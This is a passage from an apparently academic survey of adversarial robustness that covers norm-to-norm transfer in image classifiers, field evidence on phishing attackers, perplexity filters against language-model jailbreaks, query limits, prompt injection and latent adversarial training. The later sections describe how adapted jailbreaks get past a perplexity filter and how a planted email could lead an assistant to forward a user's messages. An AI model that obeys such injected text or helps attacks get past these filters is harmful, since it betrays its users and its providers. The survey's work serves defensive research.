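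| Training and radius | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Score against L2 | Mean score, six test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
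| L-infinity, 8, and L2, 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Some robustness clearly carries over. Even the worst adversarially trained network in the table has more than twice the ordinary network's mean score, and L2 training at 2,400 improved results against every test attack except Fog.

A higher L-infinity score does not reliably mean greater robustness to other attacks. As the training radius increases from 4 to 16, the score against L-infinity rises by 17 points while the mean score on the test attacks falls by almost 5. A researcher who tested only with L-infinity would have picked the network with the lower mean score and lower accuracy on clean images. Kang and colleagues think that training at large radii makes the network fit L-infinity changes but generalise less well. Adding L-infinity to L2 training doubled the computation and hardly changed the mean score.

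The mean also depends on which attacks it includes. One of the six is L1, which is closely related to L2, and another is JPEG, which is an L-infinity attack on the JPEG-encoded image instead of the pixels. Given the result for Fog, L2 training would have done worse on a benchmark with more weather attacks and fewer norm-based ones.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) rewrote the paper under the same title, using a much larger set of nineteen non-Lp attacks, eighteen of them new. The revised score, UA2, averages accuracy directly instead of dividing it by the accuracy of specially trained networks. They again concluded that existing robustness measures do not capture robustness to unforeseen attacks, and they found training strategies that did better than standard adversarial training.

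### From one norm to another

The Lp norms are closely related, so robustness should transfer most easily among them. Scionis and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models under several norms, including L1, which RobustBench leaves out. The table gives AutoAttack results on 1,000 images. The first two networks have the same architecture and come from the same research group.

| Trained against | L1, radius 12 | L2, radius 0.5 | L-infinity, radius 8/255 |
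|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| L1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| L0 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

A network trained against L-infinity attacks is about 11 points less accurate under L2 attacks than one trained against L2, and it keeps almost no accuracy under L1 attacks. The L2-trained network performs much more evenly across the three attack types. Compared with the L-infinity-trained network, it is about 13 points less accurate under L-infinity attacks but 38 points more accurate under L1 attacks.

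Robustness can also transfer better in one direction than the other. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 models by their whole curves, a model trained on L1 came third against L0 attacks, but the two trained on L0 were near the bottom under every other norm. This makes sense geometrically. If input values lie between 0 and 1, changing up to 12 of them produces an L1 size of at most 12, so an L1 ball of that radius contains every such change. An L1 attacker can also change every value slightly, which an L0 limit of a few dozen values does not allow.

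Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, offer a way to locate the weakness of L-infinity training. Besides the L1 limit, they capped how much an attack could change any single input value, and looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's successes. A cap of 8/255, for instance, restricts the attacker to the part of the L1 ball that also lies in the usual L-infinity ball.

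On ordinary networks, the cap made little difference. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attack could still work with a cap of 32/255 or less. The attacks changed more input values instead, nearly three times as many in the median case by the paper's measure. But they had to apply the cap throughout the search. On one network, an attack clipped to 16/255 after it finished succeeded on only 3.8% of images, while one that searched under the same cap succeeded on about 92%.

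Against L-infinity-trained networks, the strongest L1 attack tested kept 95% of its successes only when the change to each pixel was uncapped, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The training had apparently removed the attacks that spread small changes over many pixels and left those that concentrate large changes in a few, as we would expect if training protects mainly where the L1 and L-infinity balls overlap. A second L1 attack kept 95% of its successes with caps of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. However, even without a cap it succeeded on only 6.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 20.8% for the first attack, so it is weaker evidence about where the network fails. The CIFAR-10 attacks also had a total L1 budget of 4, a third of the usual 12.

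### Scoring a model against a list of sets

If robustness to one set does not reliably bring robustness to others, a defender can train on every set he can think of. Suppose he lists sets S₁ to Sₙ. His average and union robust risks are

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_{S_i}(f),\qquad R_{\text{union}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_i\max_{z\in S_i(x)}\mathbf 1[f(z)\neq y]\Big].$$

The average risk assumes an attacker who picks a set at random and then uses the worst perturbation in it, while the union risk assumes one who can use any set on the list for each image. Union accuracy, which is one minus the union risk, cannot exceed the accuracy against the hardest single set.

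The L2-trained network above has an average accuracy of 60.6% under L2 and L-infinity attacks, but its accuracy against their union is at most 44.1%. Papers do not always distinguish average accuracy from union accuracy. The "Union" column in *Generalist++* (2025), for example, is the average of a model's accuracy under L-infinity and L2 attacks, so its figures aren't comparable with true union accuracy.

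### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh (2019) proved that in some tasks no model can do well against all the perturbation types considered. Their example has one strong clue to the label and many weak, noisy ones.

Suppose each input has one strong number and 400 weak ones. For a "yes", the strong number is 1 and each weak number is 0.05. For a "no", the signs are reversed. One attacker has an L-infinity limit of 0.1, and the other has an L1 limit of 2.

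The L-infinity attacker can take an input whose correct answer is "yes" and change every weak number from 0.05 to −0.05, leaving the strong number at 1. The L1 attacker can take an input whose correct answer is "no" and spend its whole budget moving the strong number from −1 to 1, leaving the weak numbers at −0.05. The resulting inputs are identical, so a model that answers "yes" resists only the L-infinity attack, and a model that answers "no" resists only the L1 attack. The same happens with the signs swapped.

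So the model's accuracies against the L-infinity and L1 attackers can add up to at most 100%. A model that uses only the strong number is always right against the L-infinity attacker and always wrong against the L1 attacker. A model that adds up the weak numbers gets 20 for a clean "yes". The L1 attacker can lower this only to 18, but the L-infinity attacker can lower it to −20. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations and show that a similar conflict can arise between Lp changes and spatial ones.

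Real photographs have many more clues than this, so the proof doesn't show how severe the conflict is in practice. Tramèr and Boneh therefore trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several attacks at once, using either the average loss over the attacks or the loss under the worst one. None was as robust to each attack as a network trained on that attack alone. On MNIST, training against L-infinity, L1 and L2 together gave only about 50% accuracy. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which training makes the gradients useless to the attack without making the network robust. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore came from a training failure, and better training might recover it.

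### Better ways to train on several norms

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2020), Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter combined the attacks within each step instead of running them separately. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), starts from the current change δ and tries one step for each norm. The L-infinity step moves every number by the same amount, the L2 step moves along the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the few numbers that affect the loss most. MSD projects each result back into the corresponding ball and keeps the one with the highest loss:

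$$\delta_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\{\delta^{(1)},\delta^{(2)},\delta^{(\infty)}\}}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big),\qquad \delta^{(p)}=\Pi_p\big(\delta_t+v_p(\delta_t)\big).$$

Here v<sub>p</sub> is the step for norm p and Π<sub>p</sub> is the projection into its ball. The attack can therefore switch norms partway through if it gets stuck in one. They reported 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the union of an L-infinity ball of radius 0.03, an L2 ball of radius 0.5 and an L1 ball of radius 12.

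That figure now looks too high. The last row of the norm table above is a model from Maini's group, and its accuracy against AutoAttack was 35.5% under L-infinity alone, so its union accuracy can't be higher than that. The L-infinity radius was slightly larger, at 0.0314, but this is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 11 points. If both results are for the same network, stronger attacks probably account for most of the difference.

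The network trained only on L2 does better than this one in all three columns. The two came from different groups with different training recipes, so the comparison doesn't show that training on a list is useless. It does suggest that improvements in ordinary adversarial training can matter as much as having the right list.

Not every norm needs its own attack. As *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) recounts, Croce and Hein showed that a model certified against L1 and L-infinity changes also has a certificate for the norms in between. For a linear classifier, the reason takes a few lines. Let w be its weights, scaled to an L2 length of 1. An L1 attacker with limit ε₁ can move the score by ε₁‖w‖<sub>∞</sub>, an L-infinity attacker with limit ε<sub>∞</sub> by ε<sub>∞</sub>‖w‖₁, and an L2 attacker with limit r by r. Since ‖w‖<sub>∞</sub>‖w‖₁ is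 at least ‖w‖₂², which is 1,

$$\max\big(\varepsilon_1\lVert w\rVert_\infty,\;\varepsilon_\infty\lVert w\rVert_1\big)\;\ge\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

If neither an L1 attacker with limit ε₁ nor an L-infinity attacker with limit ε<sub>∞</sub> can change a linear classifier's answer, an L2 attacker with limit √(ε₁ε<sub>∞</sub>) can't either. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 12 and 8/255, that L2 limit is 0.61, more than the standard 0.5. Robustness to the L1 attacker alone guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.22, and robustness to the L-infinity attacker alone guarantees only 0.03. Neural networks aren't linear, so training them on L1 and L-infinity attacks doesn't guarantee L2 robustness, but the linear result is a reason to use the training computation on those two.

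Work since then has mostly made multi-norm training more stable or reduced the computation it needs. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one norm at random for each batch of images, so a training step takes no more computation than with a single norm. Enyi Jiang and Gagandeep Singh reported up to 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 with RAMP in 2024. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to the RAMP framework and claims the best union accuracy so far at two choices of radii.

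One choice of radii is 2/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Changing all 3,072 input values by 2/255 gives an L2 length of 0.43, so the L-infinity ball lies inside the L2 ball. The union of the three balls is therefore the union of the L2 and L1 balls, and a perfect attack on the L2 ball would already cover the L-infinity ball. The other choice, with radii of 8/255, 1.5 and 12, is a more demanding test of robustness to all three norms.

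Uncertainty about the radius alone takes fewer resources to handle. The network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* takes the assumed radius as a setting and needs only 4.6% more parameters.

### Longer lists

MultiRobustBench, which Sihui Dai and colleagues released in 2023, tests 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, including attacks not defined by norms, such as spatial and colour changes. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. The 3.3% that Dai, Xiang and colleagues cite in their argument for resilience comes from this benchmark. The worst case across the 180 attacks partly reflects the strongest settings that the organisers included, so a figure this low doesn't mean that the models fail against every moderate attack.

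*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started with an L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network, trained it further on one of 21 attacks at a time, and measured how robustness to the others changed. Training on Lp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour or geometry, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce Lp robustness. Across all attack pairs, the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

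This asymmetry may look larger than it is because the test started with a network already robust to L-infinity changes, which had a lot of Lp robustness to lose and little semantic robustness. Finding out how much of the effect is a real conflict would require repeating the test from an undefended network, or from one trained on semantic attacks first.

Purification methods avoid training on a list of perturbations by using a generative model to remove suspected perturbations from an image before it is classified. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) finds that adversarially trained models defend mainly against the attacks they were trained on, while purification works across different norms. The paper proposes its own purification method, so the comparison may favor purification. It also finds that adversarial training holds up better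 than earlier purification methods when the norm stays fixed and only the attack algorithm changes. Purification results may therefore depend more on which attack was used in the evaluation, so we should be cautious about their apparent generality.

### Where Lp training does help

Mangal and colleagues cite findings that improving Lp robustness can also improve robustness to changes outside the ball, and several results above support these findings. L-infinity training protected against recolouring, and L2 training more than tripled the mean score on ImageNet-UA.

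Lp training can also help with changes that no attacker has optimised. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 experiment, L-infinity training raised accuracy on three new corruptions by about 12 points. Training directly on other corruptions did better, but it used recorded examples of similar changes, which the L-infinity defender did not have.

Lp robustness therefore helps against some perturbations outside the ball, but the benefit is uneven, and a defender can't infer its size from the Lp score. The benefit is large for recolouring, L2 changes and some corruptions, and close to zero for small bends, lines drawn across digits and, in many L-infinity-trained models, L1 changes.

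### What predicts transfer

Overlap between the perturbation sets explains much of this pattern. A model trained on one set should resist the perturbations that set shares with another. This accounts for the recolouring results, the carry-over from L1 to L0, and the failure of L-infinity training to protect against concentrated changes. But overlap can't explain everything. The L-infinity set at radius 32 contains every perturbation in the set at radius 4, yet the network trained at radius 32 scored 42 against L2 attacks, while the one trained at radius 4 scored 74. The larger set may have been too hard for the network to learn well.

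How smoothly a network's features vary also affects whether robustness carries over. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal raised accuracy against spatial distortions by penalizing feature variation, even though they trained only on Lp balls.

More capable L-infinity models also improve under other norms, but by less. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, an older L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model and one of the strongest had these scores:

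| L-infinity-trained model | L1, radius 12 | L2, radius 0.5 | L-infinity, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 4.7% | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| Among the strongest | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% |

Robustness to the training norm rose by about 17 points, while robustness to L2 attacks rose by 12 and to L1 attacks by fewer than 7. At that rate, improving scores on the RobustBench table would take a very long time to produce a model that resists L1 attacks.

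Two models with nearly the same L-infinity score can also differ widely in their robustness to other perturbations. On ImageNet, one L-infinity-trained network scored 45.2% against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 and 8.6% against L1 changes of up to 40. A vision transformer scored 46.0% and 36.0% on the same tests. The models differ in both architecture and training recipe, so we can't say which caused the L1 gap. The gap is larger than most reported gains from multi-norm training, and a defender could benefit from it just by testing both models before choosing one.

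Extra or altered training data without adversarial examples helped less than L2 adversarial training. In the ImageNet-UA tests, training on about a billion images raised a large network's mean score from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training picture, raised a smaller network's score from 13.2 to 23.2. Both are far below the 50.7 of L2 training. But L2 training lowered clean accuracy by almost 10 points, while AugMix raised it slightly, so a defender who expects few attackers might still prefer AugMix.

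All of these answers depend on attacks that researchers chose because they could compute them. Kang and colleagues needed attacks with gradients, which ruled out changes such as a mesh bag over an apple. They also set each attack's maximum strength at the point where a specially trained network fell below 25% accuracy or the images began to confuse people, so a few "failures" at the strongest settings may be images that no longer clearly show the original object. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which tests L-infinity-trained models on L1, L2 and common corruptions, notes that all its perturbations are synthetic and that robustness to them may not match robustness to real ones.

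## What limits attackers of deployed systems, including language models

Researchers designed every perturbation in these tests, so the results can't show how other people try to beat a classifier. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence in industry records. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of AI failure reports that had more than 1,600 entries in August 2022. "Evasion" returned two entries, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined a security company's logs.

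### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The company runs a detector for phishing pages, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. Several image classifiers examine each page, including one that identifies logos and another that detects forms. The detector blocks or allows most pages automatically, and human analysts check the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues considered only the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022, and started from 9,174 uncertain cases.

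Two of the researchers went through the screenshots, asking whether each could be an adversarial example, and stopped when they had 100. By then they had looked at 4,600 pages. The rest had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from its training data. The 100 pages used these tactics, sometimes several at once:

| What the phisher did | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
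| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the logo or text | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Added extra forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised words such as "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

None of these tactics requires knowledge of the model, and phishers have used some of them for decades against software that reads text in images. Most also fall far outside the usual Lp balls. Removing a logo, for instance, can change the pixels it covered by almost the full range. The phisher's main constraint is that the page must still convince a victim, and people evidently accept pages with blurred logos and a box labelled "Passwrd".

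The paper's title is about how attackers search, which is a separate question from how much they can change an input. An attacker with gradients could use them on a perturbation set much larger than an Lp ball, and one confined to the ball could still search by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a trial-and-error attacker, who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best. The evidence against the ball is therefore the list of tactics, not the lack of gradients.

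The list also shows that distance is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Cullen and colleagues call the size of a certified ball a reliable proxy for that effort, but elsewhere in the same paper they deny that a certificate measures it, because an attacker can use the certificate as a guide. For phishing, the second claim is closer to the truth. Deleting a logo is a large change that takes almost no effort, while making a faint pattern that fools the detector takes skill and some way of testing it.

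### Who can reach the model

An attacker needs access to the model or a good substitute for it to test changes. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked people who build AI systems how much access outsiders have. The survey had 43 questions and ran from April to July 2023. Of the 271 respondents, 201 answered every question, and about half had models in production.

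About a third of the systems described (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs, but gave them no access to the model's weights or training data. Another quarter gave outsiders no access. Black-box evasion was possible for 34.6% of the systems. Only 4.1% were open to white-box evasion, the setting that PGD and most of AutoAttack require.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that outsiders can make with the number that published black-box attacks need, using an existing survey of 11 such attacks.

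| Queries allowed | Respondents | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.5% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

They conclude that researchers have concentrated on a range that is rare in practice. This overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000. The eight attacks in the middle range could run within the query limits of at least 24% of the respondents' systems. Reducing the number of queries they require to below 100 would raise that share by at most another 20 percentage points.

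The survey asked who can send inputs but not what those inputs may look like, which is a more basic limit for our purposes. Attackers with unlimited queries may or may not stay close to a starting input. The respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through social media and personal contacts, and most worked in Europe or North America. They could report only the kinds of access they knew about, so systems may be more exposed than the survey suggests.

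Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues object in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that researchers often assume attackers have access to a system without asking how they got it. Their example is a 2023 paper on hospital software that looks for suspicious access to patient records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who opens other records to make one illegitimate access look normal. The 2023 paper assumes that this person can inspect the software and knows at least 30% of the accesses in the hospital's log.

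A typical week in the data has 82,498 accesses, so 30% is almost 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140. This is probably too low, because the doctor also sees some of what colleagues do, but the true number would have to be more than 170 times as large for the assumption to be realistic. A member of the IT staff might know of enough accesses, but could probably bypass the detector.

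Eykholt and colleagues think this leniency has held back defences. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs. A company can also watch for users who send thousands of strange queries and block them before they find a change that works. Researchers usually don't count such measures because they assume the attacker knows the defence and can query freely. That assumption makes sense for testing whether a model is robust, but it can lead researchers to badly underestimate the security of a system that uses the model.

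### Time, skill and the rest of the system

Apruzzese and colleagues, including a co-author from Meta, describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first tries to detect automated activity, the second fake or stolen accounts, and the third accounts that behave unlike ordinary users. Only the fourth examines what the post contains, and the image classifiers that researchers usually attack are mostly used there. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post.

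As an invented example, suppose a spammer has a 30% chance of getting past each of the four layers, independently of the others. He then gets past all four in 0.8% of attempts. Halving his chance against either the image classifier or the fake-account detector would halve this figure, and improving the detector may be much cheaper. In reality the layers share information, so the chances aren't independent, but the example still shows why a company might reasonably not spend much on adversarial training.

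The number of queries can also be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to change ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would all miss them, without altering how the pages looked in a browser. Four teams managed all 70 evasions:

| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two specialists, who finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | – |
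| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated |

The winners used the fewest queries because the rules rewarded that, but they needed a lot of expertise and were the last to finish. They spent some of the 42 days waiting to see what other teams did, so calendar time exaggerates their effort. The fourth team made about 30 times as many queries and probably spent much less human time. With the methods they used, a limit of 500 queries would have stopped the third and fourth teams but not the specialists.

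This contest also gives an extreme example of a perturbation set that pixel distance can't describe. Attackers changed only the HTML and had to keep the pages looking the same, so the distance between the screenshots before and after was essentially zero.

### What the records leave out

The phishing study could find only attacks that left the detector unsure. If a gradient-based attack worked perfectly, the detector would confidently classify the page as harmless, and the analysts would never see it. The sample therefore leaves out the most successful attacks of every kind, including any that stayed inside an Lp ball.

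A screenshot also can't show how an attacker made the page. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain that none of the 100 pages came from a gradient-based attack without asking the attackers. Even if the reviewers could recognise such attacks perfectly and the 100 pages were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

The incident database has a different gap, since it contains only failures that someone noticed, reported and described in the right words, and companies have reasons not to publicise a successful attack. More recent papers have not necessarily filled these gaps. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this instead of reporting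 a new search.

Records of past attacks also can't show what attackers would do if their current methods stopped working. In a made-up example, a phisher earns $20 for each page that gets past a detector. Blurring the logo is free and works 10% of the time, while a tool that computes better changes costs $500 and works 60% of the time. Blurring earns an average of $2 a page and the tool earns $12, so the tool is worth buying for anyone who plans to post more than 50 pages. If its price fell to $100, it would be worth buying for more than 10 pages.

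If the detector learned to recognise every blurred logo, the phisher would buy the $500 tool for anything over 42 pages. The perturbations a company sees therefore depend partly on the defences it already has. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the expensive part of an adversarial attack is the engineering needed to produce many varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not the optimisation. If that engineering becomes cheap, records from 2022 will be a poor guide to later attacks.

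The field evidence still establishes that attackers make large, visible changes to images when such changes work, but it is much weaker evidence that they never make small ones.

### When the attacker writes the whole input

The survey by Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Outsiders can usually send text to a language model and read its reply, because that is how the product works. Many of the survey's respondents denied outsiders this kind of access to their systems. An attacker of a language model also writes the whole message, as a spammer does, so there is usually no original to measure a distance from.

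*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) replaces distance with a limit on how unusual the text may be. Some successful jailbreaks contain nonsense strings that nobody would write for any other purpose. A provider could refuse such messages, and an attacker who knew this would have to keep the text reasonably normal.

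To measure how normal a text is, Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, in a collection of about a trillion tokens. If C counts how often something occurs, the estimated probability that token w<sub>n</sub> follows token w<sub>n−1</sub> is

$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}.$$

They add 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection gets a very small probability instead of zero. Eight tokens in a row contain seven pairs, and the perplexity of the eight tokens is

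$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

Perplexity is a kind of average of how surprising the pairs are. If every pair has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. A message is allowed if every run of eight tokens in it has a perplexity below 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of their sample of real text would pass.

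Suppose a run has three ordinary pairs, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and four rare ones, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The product of the inverses is 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>24</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup>, and its seventh root, the perplexity, is about 19,300, so the run passes the filter. With two ordinary pairs and five rare ones, the product is 10<sup>34</sup> and the perplexity is about 72,000, so the filter rejects the run. An attacker can therefore include some very strange text if he mixes in enough ordinary text.

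Unlike the Lp ball, a limit on perplexity is one that a provider can enforce. A company that receives an altered photograph can't measure how much the attacker changed it without the original, but perplexity depends only on the message received. The provider can also compute perplexity from a simple table of counts, without the neural networks that perceptual distances rely on.

But normal text can still be a jailbreak. Boreiko and colleagues tested five kinds of automated attack on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. They first ran each attack without the limit, then adapted it to stay within it. The strongest attack succeeded on an average of 89% of requests without the limit and 82% with it. The filter stopped nearly all of that attack's original messages, so a test without adaptation would have made the filter look like an excellent defence.

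A stricter threshold, which only 95% of real text would pass, helped more. With it, Boreiko and colleagues found that the strongest attack's success rate reached only about 25% on Llama 2 7B, an early open model from Meta, compared with 63% at the original threshold. A provider using the stricter threshold would refuse about one ordinary text in twenty. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing ordinary text is likely to remain.

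The threshold also means different things in different languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated the test requests and counted how many the filter refused:

| Language | Refused |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 0.0% |

The requests were harmful in every language, so the differences come from how unusual the text looked rather than what it asked for. The collection was officially English only, and a provider using this filter would turn away most Finnish speakers. The provider could add Finnish text, but any measure of normality depends on whose writing it is based on.

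### Limits on compute and queries

Boreiko and colleagues also report how much computation each attack needs, measured in arithmetic operations. In a smaller test with 50 requests, the strongest attack on Llama 2 7B had these results:

| Filter | Success | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Counts of token pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Perplexity according to the attacked model | 62% | 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

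If the attacker has a fixed computing budget, the filter that uses the model's own perplexity looks stronger than the one that uses pair counts, because the attack needs over four times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of robustness, since the attack eventually works just as often against both. A processor that does 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would finish the attack in about 9 minutes against the pair counts and 39 minutes against the model's own perplexity. The extra half hour would hardly matter to someone who wants one jailbreak, though it might if they wanted thousands.

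A compute limit also goes out of date as hardware and attacks improve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes an automated attack that took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a jailbreak for the models of the time.

A limit on the number of queries is easier for a provider to enforce. If each attempt has an independent chance q of success, an attacker with m attempts succeeds at least once with probability

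$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. Someone with ten accounts and ten attempts on each gets a hundred attempts, so the effectiveness of a query limit depends on how well the provider can recognise accounts that belong to the same person. A limit is also less useful when a single success does lasting harm. An attacker who has obtained dangerous instructions can copy them and doesn't need to ask again, whereas a spammer has to keep getting messages through.

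None of these limits applies in the same way to a model whose weights are public. An attacker can run it on his own computer without a filter or a query limit. He can also retrain it, and as Rando and colleagues point out, he doesn't have to preserve its general abilities as long as he gets the harmful output he wants. Because he can change the model as well as its inputs, a set of allowed input perturbations doesn't fully describe what he can do.

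### Control over part of the input

Even an attacker who writes the whole message doesn't control everything the model reads. Boreiko and colleagues assume that the attacker can't remove the provider's instructions, change the format of the conversation or write the beginning of the model's reply.

He controls less in a prompt injection, in which he hides instructions in material that a model reads on someone else's behalf. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and a stranger wrote the email so that the assistant would forward the user's other messages to him. The stranger controls the email but not the user's request. If u stands for everything the user and the developer wrote, and z for the email, the perturbation set is

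$$S(u,z)=\{(u,z') : z' \text{ is any text up to the permitted length}\}.$$

This set restricts where the attacker may make changes, but the number of changes is limited only by the permitted length. It resembles the set in the test by Gilmer and colleagues where the attacker could change only a digit's background.

The restriction is realistic because it follows from how the system works. A developer can also check some failures without judging the text, such as whether the assistant forwarded the messages. Rando and colleagues agree that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, but doubt that it can easily be turned into a standard test problem. The space of possible texts is vast, and the attack may take several steps. A realistic test also needs a simulated mailbox, calendar or shop, which takes a lot of work to build. Defining the set of texts an attacker can use is therefore much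 easier than finding the worst text in it.

### A ball around the model's activations

Latent adversarial training brings the Lp ball back in a different place. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), by Casper, Schulze and colleagues, belongs to this line of work. The training changes the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, instead of its input. Call the layers up to some point h and the remaining layers g. The objective is then

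$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

For a language model, x might be a request for dangerous instructions and y a refusal. The inner part searches for a small change to the activations that would make the model comply, and the outer part trains the model to refuse anyway. Gradients work well for this search because activations are continuous, whereas text changes only in whole tokens.

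Defenders hope that many different jailbreaks have similar effects inside the model, so that training against those effects would also protect against wordings nobody has thought of. If an attacker's text x′ produces activations within ε of h(x), and the right response is still y, the loss on x′ can't exceed the inner maximum. A model that resists every change in the latent ball therefore resists every such text, foreseen or not.

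The defender doesn't know which attacks satisfy that condition. A jailbreak may be much longer than the plain request, and a language model produces a separate list of activations for each token, so the two sets of activations may differ in size. Even a text of the same length may move the activations far outside the ball. The ball may also contain activations that no text can produce, and training against those wastes effort on impossible attacks.

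A latent radius has no fixed meaning. If a designer multiplies all the activations in h by 10 and makes g divide them by 10 before using them, the model gives the same answer to every input as before, but a latent radius of 1 now allows only a tenth of the change it used to. So a model that withstands a latent radius of 5 isn't necessarily more robust than one that withstands a radius of 1. With pixels, a radius of 8/255 at least allows the same change for every model.

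Rando and colleagues list latent adversarial training among several kinds of defence whose security nobody can quantify in a well-defined way. They add that the original evaluations of some of these defences were too optimistic. A defender can still use latent adversarial training, but has to judge it by attacks on the deployed model's actual inputs, including kinds of attack that were not used to choose the layer or the radius.

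### The argument for precise toy problems

Such tests are hard to interpret, which is partly why Rando and colleagues argue for precise problems like the Lp ball. They kept this position in the 2026 conference version of their paper.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage he has just typed, the output is harmful but gives him no new information. A rule that counts every harmful output as an attack would include this case, and there is no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

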